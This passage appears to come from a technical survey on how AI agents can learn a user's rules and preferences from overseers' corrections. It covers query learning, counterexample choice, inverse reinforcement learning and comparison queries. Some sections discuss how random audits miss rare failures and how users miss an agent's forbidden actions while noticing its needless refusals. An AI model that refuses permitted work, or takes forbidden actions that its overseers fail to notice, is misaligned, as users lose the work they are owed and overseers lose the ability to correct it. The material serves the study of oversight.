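The simplest example is again a rule with a single hidden exception. If the learner must always propose a rule with exactly one exception and names the wrong case, the overseer can reply that this case is permitted. That reply eliminates only one candidate, so the learner may need 2^*n* − 1 proposals. The learner can avoid this problem if it may propose a rule with no exceptions, but richer classes of rules have no such workaround.

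Angluin used the term *approximate fingerprint* for a case on which only a tiny share of the candidates agree with the proposed rule. When the overseer returns that case as a counterexample, the learner can eliminate only that share. If every proposal of reasonable size has such a case, the class has the approximate fingerprint property, and no learner can succeed with polynomially many proposals of polynomial size. Hayashi and colleagues note that Gavaldà, with a slight change to the definition, proved the converse, that a class without the property is learnable from polynomially many equivalence queries alone.

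Finite automata have this property. Angluin's proof uses strings of binary digits, which can stand for an agent's log. Suppose the log has 60 stages. In each stage, the agent fills in a plan with 60 yes-or-no items and later a report on the same items. The user checks one item per stage, possibly a different one each time, and permits the log if the report matches the plan on every checked item. The learner has to find out which items the user checks. There are 60⁶⁰ candidate rules, and an automaton with 10,802 states is enough to represent any one of them.

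When the learner proposes an automaton, the overseer first looks for a log that the automaton rejects even though every report fully matches its plan. If such a log exists, the overseer returns it as a counterexample. Every candidate accepts such a log, so the learner can't eliminate any of them.

If the automaton accepts all the perfect logs, the overseer uses the fact that the automaton has too few states to store a whole plan. There are 2⁶⁰ possible plans, so an automaton with up to 12,000 states must reach the same state after many different plans. Angluin's counting argument shows that two of these plans differ on more than a quarter of the items. Because the automaton is in the same state after either plan, it processes a report that matches one as if it also matched the other. By using this in every stage, the overseer can construct a log that the automaton accepts even though every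 report in it is wrong on more than 15 items.

The overseer returns this log and says that the user forbids it. A candidate conflicts with this answer only if all 60 of its checked items are among those that match, which is true of at most (3/4)⁶⁰ of the candidates, or about one in 31 million. A learner that relies on counterexamples alone may therefore need more than 31 million proposals.

Yes-or-no questions solve the same problem quickly. The learner asks about a log whose report is wrong on half the items in one stage and right everywhere else. The answer shows which half contains the checked item. Six such questions identify the item in one stage, and 360 identify the items in all the stages, which is close to the information-theoretic minimum of 355.

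### Why corrections alone fail for forbidden combinations

Angluin's argument also applies to forbidden combinations. Suppose there are 1,000 permissions, and the user forbids 20 combinations of five permissions each. The learner may propose any list of up to 100 combinations. The overseer picks one permission from each combination on the list and imagines an agent that has every permission except the ones picked. The proposed rule allows this agent because it lacks a permission from each listed combination. The overseer replies that the user forbids it.

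This gives the learner almost no information, because the agent still has at least 900 of the 1,000 permissions and all but about one in 55 million of the candidate rules would forbid that. With proposals alone, the learner would need tens of millions of them to find the right rule. If it can also ask yes-or-no questions, it needs 21 proposals and at most 20,000 questions, or about 1,100 questions with halving.

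The 100-combination limit keeps the arithmetic simple, but the full proof covers lists of any polynomial length. In that proof, the overseer takes away permissions that many of the combinations share. If a listed combination is very small, the overseer can instead reply that the user permits it, as nearly every candidate predicts.

Counterexamples alone are enough when there are few possible combinations. If there are 30 permissions and the learner knows that the user forbids only pairs, it can start by forbidding all 435 possible pairs. Each counterexample is then a set that the user permits, and the learner removes every pair in that set from its forbidden list. Angluin showed that this kind of method works for combinations of any fixed size, and here it takes at most 436 proposals. The learner may forbid too much at first, but it never allows anything that the user forbids. However, the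 number of possible combinations grows quickly with their size. There are more than eight trillion ways to choose five permissions out of 1,000.

Later work has narrowed down how badly corrections alone can do. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) gives an algorithm that uses only equivalence queries to learn general DNF rules, which may also contain "not". For rules of polynomial size, the number of queries is exponential in roughly the square root of *n*, and a known lower bound nearly matches it. The paper also proves that no polynomial-time method can learn DNF rules from equivalence queries alone, even when the number of combinations grows only as fast as log *n*. *Decision trees have approximate fingerprints* (1996) shows the same difficulty for decision trees, which reach a verdict through a branching series of tests.

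### What the learner may propose

All these negative results restrict the form of the proposals. Without that restriction, the learner can propose the majority verdict of the remaining candidates on every case. Angluin calls this strategy majority vote. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so log₂ |C| proposals are enough. For the 20 combinations among 1,000 permissions, that is about 800 proposals instead of tens of millions.

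The proposed rule is a vote among some 10²⁴⁰ candidates, which nobody could write out as a short list of combinations. The restriction is therefore reasonable when a person must read and approve a rule. It is less relevant when a company deploys a neural network and waits for users to flag its mistakes, because the users react to what the system does and never read its rule. The theorems don't show that learning from corrections must fail in that case. But the learner would still have to compute its proposals, and Angluin cites Kearns and Valiant's result that predicting the verdicts of an unknown automaton is as hard as certain problems in cryptography.

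The negative results also assume that the overseer may return the least helpful counterexample. Random cases are much more informative. By the PAC bound for finite classes, about 25,000 random logs with the user's verdicts would be enough to learn the rule about plans and reports to within 1% error, with 99% confidence. Asking the overseer for the shortest counterexample doesn't help in general, as *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* (Ibarra and Jiang) proves for finite automata. In the plans-and-reports example, every candidate rule concerns logs of the same length, so the overseer can still choose an unhelpful counterexample. The paper also proves that automata become learnable in polynomial time if the overseer always returns the counterexample that comes first in dictionary order.

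## Does it matter who finds the counterexample, and which one?

The methods in the previous section need an overseer who can either certify a complete rule or point to a mistake in it. No person can do this for the policy of a capable AI agent, which covers more situations than anyone could list. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) shares Angluin's doubt that people could judge a whole rule, and doubts that automated systems could either.

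The usual reply is that random checks can replace that judgement if the overseer accepts a rule that is nearly right.

### Random checks in place of a verdict

Suppose an agent proposes a rule, and the overseer checks the rule's verdicts on cases drawn at random from the agent's work. If a verdict is wrong, that case is the counterexample. If every verdict is correct, the overseer accepts the rule.

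The overseer needs to know how many clean checks are enough. If the rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases, each check misses the problem with probability less than 1 − ε. The chance that *m* independent checks all miss it is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). To keep this chance below δ, the overseer needs

*m* ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,996 checks. A rule that is wrong in more than 1 in 1,000 cases has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. At ten seconds per check, this takes a little over eight hours.

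A learner that makes many proposals has many chances to pass by luck, so the overseer has to divide δ among the proposals. Angluin allowed the *i*-th proposal a δ/2^*i* chance of passing by luck, since these shares never add up to more than δ. The *i*-th proposal then needs (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2) checks that find no error. The learner of forbidden combinations needed up to 17 proposals for 30 permissions, and the 17th would take 14,780 checks.

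Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020), in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*, prove that the shares can shrink more slowly, so the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of *i*. With shares of δ/(*i*(*i* + 1)), for example, the seventeenth proposal takes up to 8,720 checks. Bad proposals usually fail much sooner, and one that is wrong on 10% of cases lasts ten checks on average.

Gourdeau explains that this substitution works for any class a learner can efficiently identify with membership and equivalence queries, so the learner can meet the PAC standard on that class with membership queries and random examples. Forbidden combinations are one such class, and in 2023 it was still unknown whether random examples alone would be enough to learn them.

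The overseer gives up any assurance about failures rarer than ε. If a rule fails in one case in a million, 2,996 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding the failure, and an agent that takes a million actions a day will still make the mistake about once a day. To rule out such failures with the same confidence, the overseer would need about three million clean checks, or roughly four years of full-time work. The calculation also assumes that the agent will meet the same mix of cases in use as in the checks, which is no longer true once someone tries to trigger the mistake.

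With random checks, the overseer also returns whichever counterexample comes up first, rather than picking the least helpful one as in Angluin's negative results. How much this helps the learner depends on how many corrections it would need in the worst case.

### The Littlestone dimension

Majority vote needs at most log₂ |C| corrections when the learner may propose any rule. It also works when the learner predicts one case at a time and is then told the right answer. In that setting it is called the *halving algorithm*, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates.

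The limit of log₂ |C| corrections is often much higher than the number needed. If the user forbids exactly one of 2²⁰ combinations, the limit is 20 corrections, but a learner that starts by proposing to permit everything needs only one.

The Littlestone dimension is exactly the greatest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that predicts cases one at a time. The adversary presents a case, waits for the prediction, declares it wrong and chooses the next case accordingly. The adversary can do this for *d* rounds if there is a complete binary tree of depth *d*, with a case at every branching point, in which every path of yes-or-no answers fits at least one candidate. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree.

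For a spending limit between 1 and 2²⁰ cents, the tree is the binary search, and the dimension is 20. If the limit could be any real number, the adversary could keep halving the range forever, and the dimension would be infinite. For a single exception, the dimension is one, even with infinitely many cases, because only one candidate is left once the adversary has declared a case to be the exception.

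Nick Littlestone, who introduced the measure in 1988, also found a learner that never makes more than *d* mistakes. For each case, it splits the candidates into those that give yes and those that give no, and predicts the answer of the group with the higher dimension. A mistake leaves it with the other group, whose dimension must be lower than *d*, because if both groups had dimension *d*, placing this case on top of their two trees would give a tree of depth *d* + 1. A learner that proposes all these predictions together as one rule therefore needs at most *d* corrections, although Gourdeau notes that finding the dimension can take a great deal of computation.

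Both strategies can produce a rule that makes no sense. Braverman and colleagues give the example of learning a ranking. Suppose an agent knows that its user ranks travel options in one of three orders: train, plane, bus; plane, bus, train; or bus, train, plane. Two of the three orders put the train above the plane, two put the plane above the bus, and two put the bus above the train. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and the agent has no first choice to book. Braverman and colleagues remark that a user would reject such an answer as a hallucination.

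There are other reasons to restrict the learner to rules in the class. Developers usually update a model by changing the parameters of a fixed architecture, which keeps it within one class. A vote among a vast number of candidates would also take a lot of computation each time someone used the system.

The restriction can require many more queries when the overseer is unhelpful. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) characterises what a learner can achieve with equivalence queries using the Littlestone dimension and the *strong consistency dimension*, which is roughly the size of the largest certificate needed. If there is exactly one exception, the Littlestone dimension is one, but the strong consistency dimension is very large.

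### Counterexamples that nobody chose to mislead

If a proper learner has to name the one exception among *n* cases, an adversary can force *n* − 1 proposals by always replying that the named case is permitted. Braverman and colleagues consider random replies instead. A wrong proposal disagrees with the target on only two cases, the named case and the real exception. If the reply is equally likely to be either, each wrong proposal has a 50% chance of revealing the exception. The learner then needs about three proposals on average, including the correct one, however large *n* is.

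*The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) had already shown that this works for every finite class C. If the counterexamples come at random from a known distribution, a proper learner needs at most log₂ |C| proposals on average. For the user who forbids 20 combinations of five permissions chosen from 1,000, that bound is about 800 proposals, whereas an adversary choosing the counterexamples could force tens of millions.

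Braverman and colleagues identified the property that makes random counterexamples useful. They call a way of choosing counterexamples *symmetric* if swapping the proposal and the target would not change the probability of picking any given case. The choice may depend on where the two rules disagree, but not on which rule is right. Random selection from a fixed distribution is symmetric, and so is going through a fixed list of cases and returning the first one on which the rules disagree.

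Asking for the first counterexample in dictionary order makes finite automata easier to learn, but asking for the shortest doesn't help in general. Symmetry helps explain the difference, since an overseer asked for the shortest counterexample can still choose among those of equal length with the proposal in mind.

Braverman and colleagues prove that a proper learner needs at most 2*d* + 1 proposals on average for any finite class with Littlestone dimension *d* and any symmetric way of choosing counterexamples. They also construct a symmetric overseer for each class against whom every learner needs at least *d*/2 proposals on average.

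The proof of the upper limit again uses the tree argument. Suppose the learner proposes rule A, the target is rule B, and the overseer returns a case on which they disagree. At most one of the two verdicts on that case can leave the dimension unchanged. So if the correction doesn't lower the dimension, the same case would have lowered it if the learner had proposed B and the target had been A. A symmetric overseer is equally likely to return that case in both situations, so A and B can't both be poor guesses when the other is the target.

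Von Neumann's minimax theorem, from game theory, then guarantees that the learner can randomize its proposals so that each correction has at least a 50% chance of lowering the dimension, whatever the target. Each step down takes at most two proposals on average, and the learner needs one final proposal for the correct rule.

The limit still holds if the overseer changes the target, as long as the new target fits all the earlier answers. It therefore also covers an overseer who hasn't decided about some cases when the questioning begins.

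If the counterexamples are random, the learner doesn't have to randomise its proposals. When there is only one exception, the best strategy is to name the rarest case first. If that guess is wrong, the real exception is at least as common as the named case, so it has at least a 50% chance of being the counterexample.

This also shows why the result fails for infinite classes, where there may be no rarest case. Suppose case 1 comes up half the time, case 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. Whatever case the learner names, the real exception may be far rarer, and then the reply will almost always be that the named case is permitted. So no limit on the average number of proposals holds for every target, even though the Littlestone dimension is one.

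*Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) recovers a limit for countable classes by assuming that the target also comes from a probability distribution. The learner can then ignore the least likely candidates and treat the rest as a finite class. The number of rounds depends only on the dimension and the chance of failure that the overseer will tolerate, not on how many candidates are left. For example, in a finite class of dimension 10, the chance that the learner still isn't finished after 33 corrections is under 1%, because it is at most the chance of getting fewer than ten heads in 33 coin tosses.

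A developer couldn't apply these strategies directly, because the learner has to know how the overseer chooses counterexamples and compute Littlestone dimensions for huge sets of candidates. Braverman and colleagues list the first problem among their open questions. They point to a result by Gluch and Urbanke for random counterexamples from an unknown distribution, but it applies only when the learner may propose any rule and a small error is acceptable.

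### Flags without a correction

A user who marks an output as wrong often doesn't say what the right output would have been. This makes no difference if the only verdicts are "permitted" and "forbidden", since ruling out one leaves the other. But if an agent chooses among 16 actions, marking one as wrong still leaves 15 that could be right.

Braverman and colleagues prove that, with *k* possible answers, a learner needs at most on the order of *d* · *k* · log *k* proposals, compared with order *d* when the user supplies the right answer. The extra factor, *k* log₂ *k*, is 64 for 16 actions and about 10,000 for 1,000 actions.

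Their learner treats every possible set of right answers to the flagged cases as a separate hypothesis with a weight. After a flag, it removes the sets that include the rejected answer. Among the rest, it favours those whose earlier answers had already predicted something other than the rejected output, and gives the largest relative boost to predictions that had little weight. The true set can therefore gain weight quickly even if it started with almost none.

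For some classes, no method can do much better. One example is a target that is a linear function with *k* possible values, where *k* is prime. Specifying the function takes about *d* log₂ *k* bits, but each flag provides only on the order of 1/*k* bits. It is an open question whether flags are this uninformative for the rules people actually have. Still, the result is a good reason for a developer to ask users what the agent should have done, particularly when the agent had many options.

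An overseer who rejects a whole rule without giving a counterexample provides even less information. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no learner can identify every finite automaton from such answers with polynomially many queries, even if it can also ask about single sequences. The hard targets are rules that permit just one sequence, like the combination lock.

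### Users, red teams and automated search

The theorems count proposals, but not the work of finding each counterexample. Suppose one of 2²⁰ equally common cases is an exception, and the overseer looks for counterexamples by checking cases at random. A wrong proposal disagrees with the target on two cases, so the overseer needs 524,288 checks on average to find either one. The learner makes two wrong proposals on average, which brings the total to about a million checks, as many as it would take to ask about every case in turn.

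The saving is real only if someone comes across the failures anyway. Many users of a deployed system do so in the course of their own work. But they don't report everything that goes wrong, and what they overlook affects how much the learner can gain from the failures they flag.

Suppose the agent believes that case A is the exception, when it is really case B. The agent will refuse to do A, which the user wants, and will do B, which the user forbids. A user notices a refusal at once but may never find out about a forbidden action. If users report only wrong refusals, the learner finds out each time only that the case it refused is permitted, so it has to go through the cases one by one. The users unintentionally give the same answers as Angluin's adversary. If one report in 100 concerns the forbidden action, the learner makes about 100 wrong proposals on average. Claude Code's users, who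 approved nearly all of its prompts, seem likely to have this bias toward reporting refusals.

A red team, a group of people who try to make a system misbehave, usually has the opposite bias and looks for forbidden actions that the agent will take. In this example, its first successful attack reveals the exception, which is better than a symmetric overseer could do on average, but finding that attack is the difficult part. A red team that looks only for harmful actions will never report that the agent refuses too much.

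The table applies the symmetry condition to these and other ways of finding failures.

| Who or what finds the failure | How the case is chosen | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | At random from a fixed pool of cases | Yes |
| Auditor | At random from the deployed agent's own log | Only if the agent's rule doesn't affect which cases arise |
| Test suite | First failure in a fixed order | Yes, but it can't reveal failures outside the suite |
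| Users | Whatever they notice and report | Only if they report both kinds of mistake equally often |
| Red team | Attacks aimed at the current system's weaknesses | Probably not |
| Search guided by the model's internals | Wherever the model seems easiest to mislead | Probably not, since the search can't examine the target in the same way |

A method that isn't symmetric may still be useful, but the limit of 2*d* + 1 doesn't apply to it. A developer who relies on user flags could compensate by auditing some permitted actions at random, since users are likely to miss mistakes in those actions.

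### Choosing counterexamples in program synthesis

Jha and Seshia studied the choice of counterexamples in program synthesis, where software writes a program to meet a formal specification and a checker returns a case in which the candidate program violates it. In *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), they asked whether some counterexamples let the learner succeed on classes of programs that it couldn't otherwise learn, and they extended the analysis in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015). The classes are infinite, and the learner also sees a stream of correct examples. Jha and Seshia asked whether the learner ever reaches the right program, regardless of how many rounds it takes.

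By this standard, always returning the smallest counterexample is no better than returning an arbitrary one. A learner given a large counterexample can find the smallest one itself by proposing programs that each allow only one behaviour and seeing which ones the checker rejects. This may take an extra proposal for every smaller case, so returning the smallest counterexample could still save a human overseer a lot of work.

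A checker that looks only at cases up to a fixed size makes some classes impossible to learn. If it never looks beyond the first 1,000 actions in a log, it can't find a counterexample to a rule that goes wrong only after that.

Jha and Seshia also considered a checker that returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example so far. This resembles looking for bugs by making small changes to runs that worked. The restriction can hurt a learner with unlimited memory but never help it. A learner with limited memory, however, can learn some classes with this checker that it couldn't learn with arbitrary counterexamples, though it loses the ability to learn some others. Because the checker's replies depend on the earlier examples, the learner can use those replies to reconstruct examples it no longer stores.

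More recent experiments measure how much the choice affects language models. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out hidden regular expressions. These are patterns that describe sets of strings and can express the same rules as finite automata. Software compared each proposal with the target and returned strings on which they differed. In control runs, the models received random labelled strings instead.

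On the hardest patterns in the simpler of two sets, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B succeeded in 3.2% of runs with random strings and 23.8% with counterexamples. The success rate rose to 38.1% when the model also had to explain its previous mistake and repair any proposal that didn't fit the earlier examples. On the hardest patterns in the second, more realistic set, the three rates were 38.9%, 68.5% and 74.1%.

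A stronger model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, gained less from the full method. At the second-highest difficulty level, its success rate rose from 75.0% to 85.7%, while gpt-oss-120B's rose from 19.0% to 76.2%. A model that can infer more from random examples needs counterexamples less, at least on patterns of this size.

Liu and colleagues also varied the form of the counterexamples. The software could return single strings, such as "S2#run" and "S8#run", or one pattern that covered every string with a digit in that position. With the second kind, *clustered* counterexamples, gpt-oss-120B identified 16 of 21 patterns at the second-highest level of difficulty, compared with 11 when it received single strings. One level below that, it identified 18 instead of 10. The samples are small, with one run per pattern, but clustering also helped on the harder patterns in the second set.

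An overseer could similarly object to a kind of action, such as sending any file from the payroll folder, and not just to sending the one file the agent sent. The software in the experiment knew the target exactly, so its generalisations were always correct. A person who generalises too broadly would give the learner wrong answers about every case the objection shouldn't have covered.

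## How many corrections does it take to learn what a person wants?

A rule that permits some actions and forbids others leaves out much of what people want. A traveller may accept a change of planes to save $500 but not to save $50. An agent that books trips has to learn how much the traveller would pay to avoid a change, which is a number rather than a yes or no.

Researchers usually describe what a person wants with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every state the agent can reach. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state, and the best policy yields the most reward over time. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent infers the reward function from what a person does.

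Watching a person do one task is never enough to learn what they want, because infinitely many reward functions fit what they do in it. Suppose the traveller pays $300 for a direct flight when a flight with one change costs $200. Avoiding the change is worth at least $100 to them, but it could be worth $101 or $1,000. An agent that copies this choice will always get the same task right, but it has no basis for choosing when the direct flight costs $500.

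Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) proved in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by the same amount in every state. The agent can therefore set one state's reward to zero and learn the others relative to it. To learn them, it needs to see the person's choices in different tasks.

### Corrections across many tasks

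Amin and colleagues studied an agent that works for the same person on a long series of tasks. The agent is given the reward for each task but isn't given the person's other values, which stay the same from task to task. For example, a self-driving car might be given a reward for parking, but not the information that its owner also cares about not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

In each task, the agent proposes a policy. The person accepts it if, by their own values, it is worse than the best policy by at most a tolerance ε. Otherwise the person demonstrates the best policy, which counts as one correction. This is like an equivalence query, except that the person judges a policy for the current task rather than a complete reward function. The tasks can come in any order, so a limit on the number of corrections must hold for the worst possible sequence.

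Suppose there are *d* unknown weights, each between −1 and 1. The candidates then fill a *d*-dimensional cube. The agent encloses the cube in an ellipsoid, which is a stretched sphere, and repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts as if the centre of the ellipsoid gave the person's true weights.
2. If the person corrects it, the agent keeps only the candidates that rate the demonstration's advantage over its own plan at least as highly as the centre does. This cuts the ellipsoid in half through the centre.
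3. The agent encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid and moves to the new centre.

The cut never removes the person's true weights. Under the weights at the centre, the agent's plan scores at least as high as the demonstration, since otherwise the agent would have chosen differently. Under the person's true weights, the demonstration scores higher by more than ε.

In the travel example, there might be two unknown weights, the value of avoiding a change and the value of avoiding a night flight, each between −$1,000 and $1,000. Both are zero at the first centre, so the agent books the cheapest ticket. If the traveller would rather have paid $200 more for a direct flight, the agent discards every candidate in which avoiding a change has a negative value. At the next centre, that value is about $471. The cut removes half of the ellipse, but the new ellipse includes some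 of the discarded candidates, so its area is only 23% smaller.

The guaranteed reduction gets smaller as the number of weights grows. Each correction multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(*d* + 1))), which for ten weights is a reduction of at least 4.4%. But the volume can't shrink forever. A correction only ever discards candidates that are off by more than ε/2 on at least one weight, so a ball of radius ε/4 always survives. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √*d*. Comparing the two volumes gives a limit of

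2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d* / ε)

corrections. With ten weights and ε = 0.1, the volume can fall by a factor of about 10²¹ in total, and at 4.4% each time this allows about 1,065 corrections. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the limit only to about 1,571, but 100 weights at the original tolerance raise it to about 121,000.

A realistic problem could easily have 100 weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) adapts the ellipsoid method to rewards that depend on the circumstances, and tests its general approach on data about doctors treating sepsis. If the importance of each of ten measurements, such as blood pressure, depends on ten fixed characteristics of the patient, such as age, the agent has 100 weights to learn.

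### How many corrections are unavoidable?

Amin and colleagues also proved that every method needs on the order of *d* log(1/ε) corrections in the worst case. In their proof, an adversary presents tasks that each depend on a single weight. It sets the known reward so that the agent must guess whether the weight is in the upper or lower half of its remaining range. The agent is wrong half the time, and each answer only halves the range. For ten weights and ε = 0.1, the agent needs very roughly 17 corrections.

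Most of the gap between 17 and 1,065 comes from the ellipsoid, which keeps readmitting candidates that the agent has already ruled out. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) studied a similar problem, in which a navigation app recommends a route and then receives feedback on which one the user prefers. The learner tracks the region left after all the cuts and acts on its centroid, or centre of mass. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains that, with this method, every sizeable mistake shrinks the region by a constant factor, however many weights there are.

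The same idea works for Amin and colleagues' agent. By Grünbaum's theorem, a cut through the centroid leaves at most about 63% of the volume. With ε = 0.1, the agent can then learn ten weights from at most about 80 corrections, and this limit has the same order as the unavoidable minimum. The agent does more computation, since it must remember every cut and find the centroid of a complicated shape, but this is worthwhile for the overseer.

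Counting corrections treats a slightly overpriced ticket and a ruined holiday as equal if both exceed the tolerance. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up how far each choice falls short of the best one. In its example, a hospital resident recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what the senior doctor chooses. If the senior doctor's weights and the description of each treatment are vectors of *d* numbers with length at most 1, the resident's total shortfall stays below 13√*d*, however many patients there are. No method can guarantee a total of smaller order than √*d*.

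With ten attributes, the total loss is at most about 41. The resident can therefore make no more than 41 mistakes with a loss of 1 or more, on a scale where the worst mistake has a loss of 2. This guarantee is useful to an overseer because it limits the number of serious mistakes for as long as the agent operates.

### The work behind each correction

The limit of 80 corrections doesn't include the plans the person accepts, so if the agent carries out 1,000 tasks, the person has to review 1,000 plans. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable because the person only has to say whether a plan is good enough, and they say a shortfall the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This argument seems right for a preference about flights, but it is less convincing when the plan does harm the person would object to if they knew about it.

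The person also can't tell when they can stop reviewing. If the same task keeps coming up, one demonstration is enough for the agent to get it right every time, but it may learn almost nothing about the other weights. A long run without corrections may mean only that the tasks have been similar, and a new kind of task could lead to a series of corrections years later.

A full demonstration would show what the person would do in every situation that might arise in the task, but people are more likely to show a single run. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person take over at the point where the agent went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach that point. Chance affects any single run, so the agent collects a batch of corrections before each cut. This raises the limit on the number of corrections by a factor of roughly 1/ε², or about a hundred when ε is 0.1.

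### When the agent designs the tasks

The agent needs far fewer demonstrations if it can choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues describe an artificial task in which the person can either stay in a state for good or move to a neutral state with a reward of zero. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty to each state's unknown value. The sum must be at least zero if the person stays, and zero or less if they leave.

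The agent can then adjust the bonuses and run a binary search on every state at once. After four demonstrations, it can estimate each value to within 0.1, whether there are ten states or a million. In general, the number of demonstrations is of order log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on *d*.

But each demonstration contains a separate decision for every state. With ten unknown values, the four demonstrations contain 40 yes-or-no decisions, and with 1,000 values they contain 4,000. Learning ten values takes at least 34 yes-or-no answers, because each value could lie in any of ten intervals of width 0.2, which gives 10¹⁰ possibilities. The agent's questions are therefore close to ideal, but the person's work still grows in proportion to the number of values.

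The questions are also strange. A car owner would have to decide whether to leave the car blocking a neighbour's exit forever in return for a bonus of 0.5. Most people would find it easier to say which of two ordinary outcomes they prefer.

### Adding comparisons to verdicts

Comparisons can also reduce the number of questions. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) considered a learner that can ask whether someone liked a restaurant and which of two restaurants they liked more. The learner can ask only about real cases from a fixed pool.

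The earlier rule, which limits a weighted total of cost and risk, is a straight line on a chart. A learner that can ask only for verdicts may have to ask about almost every action in the pool, because the line might cut off just one of them.

With comparisons, the learner picks 30 actions at random and asks for a verdict on each. It then uses up to 30 comparisons to find Q, the permitted action closest to the limit. P and R are the neighbours of Q on the outline of the permitted actions in the sample. Neither is closer to the limit than Q, so moving from Q in the direction of P or R never brings an action closer to the limit. The learner can therefore conclude that the user permits everything in the wedge that starts at Q and opens towards P and R. It does the same for the forbidden actions.

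Each round has at least a 50% chance of settling half of the remaining actions. A pool of a million actions therefore takes about 40 rounds on average, or at most 2,400 questions.

Kane and colleagues explain the saving with a measure they call the *inference dimension*. This is the smallest number *k* such that, in any group of at least *k* cases, the verdict on at least one can be worked out from the answers about the others. For straight lines on a chart, *k* is 5. A learner can work out the verdict on every case in a pool of *n* with on the order of *k* log *k* log *n* questions. If no finite *k* exists, the learner may need on the order of 1/ε questions to get the error below ε, which is hardly better than learning from random examples.

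With three or more graded quantities, there is no finite *k*. Kane and colleagues construct a pool in which any single action might be the only exception, without affecting how the user ranks the others. The learner then has to ask about every action individually. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that such pools are unusual under weak assumptions about where the cases come from, because a random sample is very likely to have a low inference dimension.

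Comparisons help most when attributes are yes-or-no, because a rule based on a weighted total of 20 such attributes may forbid only one of about a million combinations. If the learner can ask which of two actions is closer to being forbidden, it can compare an action with and without each attribute. Those 20 comparisons identify the riskiest combination, which is the only one that could be the single forbidden case.

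Kane and colleagues prove that a learner can work out all 2^*N* verdicts of any weighted rule on *N* yes-or-no attributes from roughly *N*² questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. They leave open whether a learner can do this with a reasonable amount of computing.

All of this assumes that the user has a sense of how acceptable each action is, and that this sense follows the same weighted total as the verdicts. A user who forbids one combination for an unrelated reason, such as a clause in a contract, may not regard similar actions as nearly forbidden. In that case, comparisons don't help the learner find the forbidden combination.

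### Comparisons instead of verdicts

A learner can also use comparisons instead of verdicts on single cases. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L*, Angluin's algorithm for learning finite automata, so that the overseer only says which of two sequences of actions is better or that they are equally good. The adapted algorithm, REMAP, learns automata that give each sequence one of several ordered grades, such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal.

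Where L* enters verdicts in its table, REMAP puts an unknown in each cell and records what the comparisons imply, such as that one unknown is greater than another. When the overseer rates two sequences as equally good, REMAP merges their unknowns, so the table never contains more distinct unknowns than there are grades. REMAP can then match rows as L* does. Before proposing an automaton, it looks for grades that satisfy all the recorded relations.

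Comparisons show the order of the sequences but may not show their grades. If one log is better than another, the better one could be safe and the other risky, or the better one could be dangerous and the other fatal. An overseer who rejects a proposal must therefore supply a counterexample and its correct grade. With *n* states and *g* grades, REMAP needs at most *n* + *g* − 1 proposals. The rule that requires a fresh review before each deployment has three states and two grades, so it takes at most four proposals, compared with three for L*.

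REMAP's questions may be easier than those of L*, but there are more of them. REMAP has to sort the *N* sequences in its table, which takes on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons, while L* needs only *N* verdicts. Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks in two simulated worlds, with a programmed teacher that always answered consistently. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of grades fits those answers.

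### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers collect comparisons on a large scale to train language models. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts which response people will prefer, and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) traces to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues.

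A developer could need fewer labels by choosing which pairs of responses people compare. Many methods choose the pair for which the estimated difference in reward is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun point out that this wastes questions. If the learner estimates that one response is better by 1 to 5 points, the range is wide, but it already settles which response is better. Their method instead asks about the pair for which the better response is least clear.

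Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs. In 99 of them, one response is better by 1 point, and in the last it is better by only 0.1. People's choices on the last pair are close to coin flips, so the learner needs many answers to see which way they lean. A method that chooses questions only by uncertainty spreads them evenly over the pairs and needs on the order of *d*/ε² answers, or 10,000 here, with *d* = 100 and ε = 0.1. Zhao and Jun's method needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε², or 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

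Half of those 200 labels still go to the pair that people care about least. Zhao and Jun require the learner to get every pair right, even when the two options are nearly tied. An overseer who doesn't mind errors on near-ties could save those labels too.

Three experiments from 2026 tested whether choosing pairs saves labels in practice. All three used software in place of people, so they don't directly measure savings in human labels.

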